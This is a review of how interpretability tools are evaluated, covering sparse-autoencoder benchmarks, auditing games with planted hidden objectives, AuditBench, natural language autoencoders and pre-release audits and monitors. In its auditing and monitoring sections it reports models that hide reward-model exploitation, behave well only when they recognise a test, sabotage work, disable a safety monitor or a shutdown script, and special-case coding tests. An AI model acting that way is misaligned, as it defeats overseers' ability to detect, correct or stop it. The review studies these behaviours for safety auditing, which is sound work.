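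Other work casts doubt on the benchmarks. Chanin, who helped to create SAEBench, scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds. Its score on targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents averaged 0.094, but the scores of two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 for a single comparison to reliably tell them apart. With 500 latents, scores on both this measure and spurious correlation removal fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either measure. Both are among the measures on which Matryoshka had done well.

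The most reliable task measure was a version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. But when Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, only 7 of 34 scores distinguished them with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which may not matter. Most of the scores closer to practical use were too imprecise to distinguish the autoencoders.

### A worked example of conflicting scores

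Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values, and others whose directions stayed completely random. If a score measures how well an autoencoder has learned the model's concepts, normally trained autoencoders should score much higher than both.

| Score | Normal training | Directions close to random | Directions fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
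| Share of variation in x explained (JumpReLU, 160 active latents) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| RAVEL (BatchTopK, 160 or more active latents) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The rows come from different designs, but the researchers report that BatchTopK also lost about 6% of its explained variation when its directions were kept close to random. Someone choosing between the first two columns would pick normal training based on reconstruction but could pick the restricted version based on RAVEL.

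One possible reason is that RAVEL trains a program on thousands of examples to choose which latents to swap. With 73,728 latents to choose from, the program may find a useful combination even if few of them represent a clear concept.

"Close to random" also allows more learning than the phrase suggests, because the rule was a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which let a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Autoencoders with fully random directions did much worse on both scores. They matched normal training on one sparse-probing comparison (0.70 each), but Chanin found that differences below about 0.035 on that measure are unreliable. The experiment is strong evidence that a good benchmark score doesn't prove an autoencoder has found the model's concepts, but much weaker evidence that training achieves nothing.

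### Which level these benchmarks belong to

The main argument for calling a benchmark for detecting harmful requests application-grounded is that it tests a practical task and measures how well a method performs it compared with the alternatives. If a company wants an automatic filter, another program will use the latents, so adding human participants would make the test less realistic.

The argument against counting these benchmarks as application-grounded evaluation is that Doshi-Velez and Kim summarize that level as "real humans, real tasks", and the benchmarks don't require any person to understand anything. In AxBench, fine-tuning came second to prompting at steering, although it changes millions of parameters without giving the user an explanation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into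 "human-understandable algorithms". A method need not meet that definition to top every benchmark in this section, and meeting it doesn't guarantee a better score than a linear probe.

The label "functionally grounded" also doesn't quite fit all of these benchmarks, although none of them has human participants. Functionally grounded evaluation requires a formal definition of interpretability, and accuracy at detecting harmful requests isn't one. The label does suit parts of SAEBench. For example, sparse probing with one latent scores an autoencoder higher if it gives each concept its own latent, on the assumption that this makes the autoencoder easier to understand. Automated interpretability uses a language model in place of a person, and Karvonen and colleagues cite work in which such judgements correlated with human ones.

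It seems best to follow Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim. A realistic test on harmful requests evaluates the claim that latents make a good automatic filter as directly as a trial with fraud analysts evaluates a claim about their work. AxBench is further from any application, since few people need a chatbot to include a randomly chosen concept in its answers. For the claim that latents help people understand a model, all of these scores are proxies, and nobody has established how well they predict what people learn.

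These studies came closest to a human test when Smith and colleagues noticed from a latent's activity that their data was flawed. They used an explanation to fix a real problem, but this happened only once, to experts who had built the tool, and there was no comparison group. To turn this anecdote into evidence, researchers could plant similar flaws in several datasets, give some engineers the latents and others the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe, and count how many flaws each group finds in an hour.

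## Auditing exercises and interpretability tools in use

In an auditing exercise, often called an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators try to find it with a fixed set of tools. Because the first team planted the flaw, it can check the investigators' answers.

These exercises come closer to application-grounded evaluation than the benchmarks do, because investigators have to work out what to look for, whereas researchers using a benchmark for harmful requests decide that in advance. Investigators also have to pick a real clue out of many irrelevant ones and follow it to a conclusion. Auditors at AI companies do the same before the company releases a model. A tool raises the success rate only if investigators manage to use it. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow application-grounded evaluation to use experts doing a simpler version of their job, which includes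 specialists auditing a practice model.

Auditing exercises remain partly artificial. Investigators usually know that the model has a flaw, so they have a reason to keep looking and can't raise a false alarm about a healthy model. A researcher also devised the flaw, and it may be easier to find than a natural one because, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out, training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal activity.

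### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known exercise. The flaw in this exercise involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. A language model that learns a reward model's mistakes can exploit them to get high scores for bad answers.

The researchers planted this flaw in a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*:

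1. They trained the model on text that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so.

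To win, a team had to discover that the model did things like adding chocolate to an omelette recipe in order to get high scores from reward models. Noticing the odd behavior without finding this cause was not enough.

Three of the four teams succeeded. These three could examine the model's internals and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit revealing responses, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts.

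This design doesn't isolate the effect of the interpretability tools, because the team that failed also lacked the training data. And if one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of its tools, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted team. To measure how much the tools add, as the fraud-detection studies did, researchers would need many teams with the data but no interpretability tools, and many others with both.

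### Agents that can play the game again

Nobody can recruit that many expert teams, and a person who has learned the answer can't play again. An AI agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps) can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

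Anthropic described interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data as key to winning. However, agents succeeded only with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, and failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the autoencoder worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. A company that audits its own model has the training data and could search it directly, so the autoencoder is worth using only if it beats an ordinary search.

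The natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in sentences. The first copy turns the activity h at one point in a text into a description z, and the second tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training reduces the squared difference between h and the rebuilt version, so z has to contain information about h. The trained versions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in h. However, this objective doesn't require the sentences to be true. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Its claims are more often right about the general theme than about details.

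The researchers tested this tool by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the flawed model with different combinations of tools and training data. They trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents.

| Training data that the agent could search | Effect of the natural language autoencoder | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable improvement |
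| Text from the first stage only | No benefit, since a search found the invented documents almost at once | No reliable improvement |
| Data from all stages | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

This design separates the interpretability tools from data access, and the new tool passes. Oddly, agents with all the data did worse than those with only the first-stage text, because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The natural language autoencoder may have helped them partly by correcting this bad search strategy, and a better investigator might not have needed that correction.

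Other choices favoured the tool. The researchers read the model's activity at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, and versions of the tool trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar flaw wouldn't know which layer to pick. The researchers also extended the marking rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which the old rules had undervalued, but this change makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones. The tool helped agents connect the odd habits to their cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

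### Fifty-six flawed models

Researchers can learn little about other flaws from a single flawed model, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using four different methods to instil each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

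The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model. It could always chat with the flawed model, and it usually had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it listed ten guesses about the flaw, and another language model checked whether any was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each flawed model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

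Three of the extra tools work without access to the model's internals. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and user sampling has it write the user's next message. Each tool came in a plain version and an assisted version, in which a second language model wrote and ran a varied set of prompts.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
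|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain versions of the same three tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Interpretability tools (average of five) | about 35% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |

(The figure for interpretability tools is a rough average of the results for the four kinds of model below.)

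One of the five interpretability tools, which steers the model towards honesty, lowers that average considerably. Its success rate was only 22.3%, partly because steered models often reported faults they did not have. The other four would average about 3 points above chat alone, still far less than the gain from assisted text completion. The best two were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about a model's internal activity, and another form of steering. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

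The test is lenient because an agent gets ten guesses and needs only one to be correct. This raises every figure in the table but shouldn't favour any particular tool much.

The usefulness of the interpretability tools depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to the behaviour, using either good examples only or both good and bad ones.

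| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average change with interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Good examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Good and bad examples | −3.8 points |

Someone who tested only the first kind of model would have concluded that interpretability helps auditors. Marks and colleagues' model had also learned about its flaw from documents, so the success of interpretability tools on it may not carry over to other flaws. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested several interpretability techniques on models with planted behaviours and likewise found that the results depend strongly on the training method. Its main results exclude sparse autoencoders because they gave so little valid signal. No one knows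 which training method produces flaws most like those that arise by accident.

### Good evidence that investigators don't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap. During development, they scored each tool separately by whether its output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this simpler test did not always help the investigator.

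Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. It never called the plain text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised.

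In other runs, the agents saw useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder gave the agents a good clue by showing active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

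This is the same problem of transfer between levels, except that the investigator is an AI instead of a person. Stronger investigators may do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap could narrow.

The autoencoder did help in one case. On a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of governments. But it did better still with activation oracles (14 runs) and assisted prefilling (15 runs). The researchers had also developed their tools on a set of 12 models that included this one.

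It is uncertain how well these results predict the tools' value to human auditors. AI agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways that people wouldn't, so Anthropic warns against firm conclusions about which tools would help people. Agents can also read through thousands of feature labels, a task that would bore a person.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three interpretability tools on flaws that had arisen on their own. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause.

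For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function call randomNum(10, 2). The call returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but the model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for instance by giving it as 2 to 9. To test whether the function's input names, "max" and "min", caused the error, the agent renamed them "a" and "b". The model then made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

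The researchers then gave another agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. Some agents had only the conversation and the edit, while others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

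None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two main target models and for agents from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool. The agents used the tools, but the outputs misled them about as often as they led them to the right answer. The outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, without connecting them. For the edits that had an effect, the natural language autoencoder stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

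Karvonen and colleagues contrast this result with the auditing games, where the same kinds of tools had helped. But in a game, the investigator has to discover a behaviour or its cause, while in their test the agent already has a candidate cause and must predict the effect of changing it, which is a form of counterfactual simulation. A tool could be good at suggesting what to investigate and still fail this test. The researchers acknowledge that anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that success on planted flaws will carry over to natural ones, but it can't show whether the natural flaws or the different task explains the difference in results.

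### Audits before a model's release

Developers already use interpretability on models they are about to release. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one of these conversations, the user's mention of vodka did not seem to trigger the switch to Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

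In this case, the intended users applied an explanation in their real job and found a real fault. This is still only anecdotal evidence of the tool's value, because no second group of auditors worked on the same problem without the tool. An auditor who saw a model answering in the wrong language might well have searched the training data for mismatched languages anyway.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have measured more about another use, detecting when a model's activity represents the situation as a test but its written answer doesn't mention one. Auditors want to know how often this happens because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. The researchers took descriptions of the model's activity at 50 random points in each answer and flagged the answer if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations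 about designing evaluations. More than 5% of answers were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested.

The researchers had no ground truth to check the measure against, so they tested whether it moved in the right direction. It rose when they added a pattern associated with being tested to the model's activity and fell when they subtracted it. On 11 evaluations with more realistic prompts, it fell or stayed the same. These results support the measure's construct validity for comparisons, but they don't validate the percentages themselves. On a test in which the model could resort to blackmail, the measure flagged fewer answers than the model's own written remarks did.

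Simpler tools may be enough for part of this work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's study of the same problem in a Claude Sonnet model, where steering with a single added pattern worked better than more complex methods.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's whole audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones, so the auditor could raise a false alarm, which is not possible in most auditing games. A program produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the five models. He classified all five correctly, which would happen by random guessing once in 32 attempts on average. He put the chance of sabotage above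 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated program alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single conversations nearly always noted the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them. The researcher found most of the proof by reading the highest-scoring conversations, including one in which a model had disabled a safety monitor that it was supposed to repair.

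The audit therefore caught the saboteurs through their behaviour rather than their internal activity. This is only weak evidence against interpretability, because these models did not try to hide. A more careful saboteur could behave well throughout the audit, which is the stronger reason to look inside a model. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss. The AuditBench results are not encouraging, since the tools did worst on the models trained most strongly against admitting their behaviour.

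### Monitoring after release

After release, a monitor checks a model's work for signs of trouble. Most monitors read the model's output, including its written reasoning, but this becomes less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team recently changed its priorities.

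According to Lindsey, the same concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, such as cyberattacks by Claude models on real systems, often to find out what the model was representing internally when it acted.

A company that runs such a monitor on its released models presumably finds it worth the cost. That would be better evidence than a benchmark score, but it wouldn't show how much the monitor catches. The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as poorly understood.

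Suppose that 100 of a million conversations contain serious misbehaviour, and that a monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,090 alarms, about one in 112 of them real. A false-alarm rate that looks excellent in a laboratory could therefore make the monitor unusable on its own, though it might still help choose which conversations a second system should examine.

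The company would also need to know what the monitor adds. If a monitor that reads only the model's text costs less to run and catches 80 of the 100 cases, the benefit of reading internal activity depends on how many of the other 20 it finds. Those cases are the hardest to count, because a developer may never learn that they happened. Auditors could estimate the benefit by planting misbehaviour in realistic conversations and comparing the two monitors, but the estimate's accuracy would depend on how closely the planted cases resembled real ones.

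## When a claim needs a test in real use

Few published papers test an explanation on people doing their own jobs. Whether this is a failing depends on the following argument, which combines points from Doshi-Velez and Kim, Amarasinghe and colleagues, and Moshkovitz and colleagues:

1. A claim that a method makes a model interpretable is a claim about what people can understand or do.
2. Computed scores and simplified tasks do not reliably establish such claims.
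3. The cost of a test in real use is proportionate to what is at stake.
4. Researchers who make such claims should therefore test them in real use.

Each premise holds for some claims and fails for others, so the conclusion does too.

### Claims about models and claims about people

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue for a strong version of the first premise, that explanations are valuable only if users can understand them and act on them. For example, a researcher might produce a good picture of a model's internal activity without changing any user's decisions.

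Some researchers study a network only to find out how it works. If they claim that a particular circuit adds numbers, they can test this by switching the circuit off and checking whether the model can still add. A trial with real users, such as accountants, would add no evidence for the claim. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this, and exempt research on model internals from their critique if its main goal is scientific understanding.

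The exemption is reasonable, but it probably covers fewer papers than one might expect. In their survey of conference papers, 76% demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical benefit, but only 11% reported a user study. Some of those benefits don't involve people, so the gap between the two figures overstates the number of missing studies. The 34 practitioners they surveyed, however, often wanted benefits that do involve people. Of these, 20 wanted explanations to enhance trust and 18 wanted help with debugging.

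A paper can also make both kinds of claim. Its experiments may show that a circuit adds numbers, while its introduction suggests that such discoveries will help auditors catch dangerous models. The experiments support the first claim but don't test the second, which is a prediction about auditors.

### Whether people are fair judges

Good evidence supports the second premise. For example, a formula helped people predict the apartment prices a model would give but made them worse at correcting its mistakes. An opponent can accept this evidence and reply that tests with people are even less reliable than computed scores.

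Nauta and colleagues collected several arguments of this kind, including that people favour simple, expected explanations over more accurate ones. One critic adds that an explanation should reflect what the model attends to rather than what people do. Studies with people may also fail to separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the model, since an accurate model tends to produce sensible-looking explanations. Other researchers can rarely replicate these studies' results.

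The bias towards simple, expected explanations mainly affects ratings. People who rate explanations of the classifier for wolves and huskies might prefer one that highlights the animal's face to one that highlights the snow. If they have to decide whether to use the classifier, though, they should reject it, and the explanation that highlights the snow is more likely to lead them to do so. People make decisions in a test on real work, so a faithful explanation does better whenever faithfulness affects the decision. A comparison group that sees the model's predictions without explanations makes it possible to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model's quality.

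The objection still has some force, because faithfulness may affect only a few decisions. Suppose one explanation of a pneumonia model shows the model's rule that asthma lowers the risk, and another omits this rule but is easier to read. On a ward where 3% of patients have asthma, the first explanation raises the share of correct decisions by 50 percentage points, but only for those patients. The second raises it by 2 points, but only for patients without asthma. Over all patients, the first explanation raises the share by 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 points and the second by 0.97 × 2 = 1.94. A trial that reported only the overall result would rank the explanation that omits the dangerous rule higher.

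A test in real use therefore can't replace a test of faithfulness, and someone who claims that an explanation is both helpful and faithful has to test for both. The computed scores still aren't evidence that an explanation helps doctors.

### What a test is worth

The third premise depends on how many decisions the result will affect. Suppose a group of hospitals thinks an explanation has a 60% chance of raising the share of correct admission decisions by 5 percentage points and a 40% chance of lowering it by 5. The group plans to use the explanation for 10,000 patients, so it would make either 500 more correct decisions or 500 fewer.

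Without a trial, the expected gain is 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 500 = 100 correct decisions. If a trial first shows whether the explanation helps, the hospitals can drop a harmful one, and the expected gain rises to 0.6 × 500 = 300. A reliable trial that costs $300,000 would therefore add 200 correct decisions at $1,500 each. For a clinic with 100 patients, the same trial would add only 2, at $150,000 each. The premise is plausible for the hospitals but not for the clinic.

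Some researchers worry that early trials would lead developers to abandon promising methods. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted computed scores for methods too immature to try on people. Small trials increase the risk of abandoning a good method. Suppose a new tool would raise the share of errors that engineers fix from 48% to 60%. A trial with 50 attempts in each condition would find a statistically significant improvement only about 23% of the time. A developer who treated every inconclusive result as a failure would abandon about three quarters of tools this good.

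This is a good reason not to demand trials too early, but the argument's conclusion is about claims, not methods. A developer who hasn't yet claimed that the tool helps engineers can keep improving it with computed scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim allows this, and Moshkovitz and colleagues don't ask anyone to stop developing methods.

A result from one workplace also may not apply to another. The fraud-detection studies, for instance, involved a single retailer. One such trial can't prove that a method helps professionals in general, but it can still show that the method helped these analysts with these payments, which is often what the company paying for the trial wants to know. Online exercises and computed scores have the same weakness, usually to a greater degree, because they have less in common with a new workplace than another workplace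 does.

### Practical tasks or complete understanding

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability similarly disagree about how soon to check their work against practical results. Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic approach, which uses practical tasks to guide safety research, from an ambitious one, which aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why their team moved from the ambitious approach to the pragmatic one. They now begin with a real goal, such as catching a model that is scheming against its developers, and look for a task on today's models where success would convince them that they were closer to that goal.

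Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. For much of 2024, they judged each autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but the researchers didn't know how small the error had to be, or what an autoencoder with that error would be good for. They learned much more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

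Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides another example. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When interpretability researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The change may have affected the model in other ways, so 8% is not an exact measure of how it would behave outside a test, but the increase gave the auditors good reason to distrust the original result.

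The DeepMind team doesn't always need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected conflicting instructions had caused this. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The team admits that its tasks are only stand-ins, because its real concern is future models. A lie detector that recognised only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The second premise therefore applies to pragmatic research too.

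Defenders of the ambitious approach argue that researchers can't plan the most important discoveries around a practical task. In the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a reader named Richard asks people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. These examples are weak evidence, since we rarely hear about researchers who followed their curiosity and found nothing. But they show that a rule requiring quick practical results could exclude some very valuable work.

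A better argument is that practical tasks cover only the problems their designers have thought of. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the forum writer testingthewaters (2026), notes that Elhage and others originally proposed reverse-engineering language models partly to anticipate safety problems in future models.

A task score can miss a problem in unlearning, which means training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. Researchers commonly measure success by how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual neurons in models that had supposedly unlearned information about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have counted these methods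 as successes.

Complete understanding may also be more achievable than the pragmatists think. Many researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to represent unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression came mostly from misreading the evidence. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neurons had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

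Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job. Even if the figures are right, knowing what each neuron does would not be enough to predict how the neurons will act together in a new situation. Practical tests of neurons have had mixed results. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering models.

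The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and wants part of the field to continue it, though its members disagree about how large that part should be. They suspect that too many researchers already choose such work because they enjoy it, and recommend checking after about two weeks whether it is leading anywhere.

The two sides are closer than this suggests, because the team also counts a falsifiable prediction as a practical task if understanding the phenomenon would serve the larger goal. An ambitious researcher who claims to understand part of a network should be able to make such a prediction. The two sides still disagree mostly about how long the researcher can reasonably work before making one.

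### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved in a pragmatic direction over the past year. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts work together. It now gives more weight to research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but no longer only at the level of their smallest parts.

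Several of Lindsey's reasons concern Anthropic's current needs. The company wants to monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write out, investigate incidents, and predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour. Other reasons concern what is feasible. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate internal activity into text are making good progress. Anthropic already bases production monitors on these tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

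The company's immediate needs would justify the change even if Cammarata is right, since a complete theory in ten years can't help with a model due for release next month. The change is therefore only weak evidence that complete understanding is impossible.

The objection about people's preferences is also more pressing for natural language autoencoders, because their sentences are much easier to read than lists of active features but can be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check these sentences during their audit. Auditors who skip this step could easily accept a false description because it is fluent.

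### Which claims survive without a test in use

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Does it need a test in real use? |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit adds numbers | The model can't add when researchers switch the circuit off, but keeps its other abilities | No |
| A model still has knowledge that it supposedly unlearned | Researchers recover the knowledge | No |
| An explanation misdescribes a model | The model does something that the explanation rules out | No |
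| Lay readers can follow a rule list | Lay readers apply it correctly | No |
| One automatic filter catches more harmful requests than another | Both filters' results on requests like those the company receives | Yes, but without human participants |
| An explanation helps doctors admit the right patients | Doctors decide better with it than with the prediction alone | Yes |
| A tool helps auditors find flaws they would otherwise miss | Auditors find more flaws with it than without it | Yes |
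| Understanding today's models will make future ones safer | Results from future models | Yes, but nobody can run it yet |

A "yes" doesn't mean that anyone has to run a trial. The clinic with 100 patients could reasonably use an untested explanation if mistakes would do little harm and nobody told its doctors that the explanation would improve their decisions.

Pragmatic and ambitious researchers both rely on the last claim in the table. For now, they can test only smaller versions of it. For example, they can use what they learned from one model to predict how its successor will behave, then check the prediction when the successor is available.
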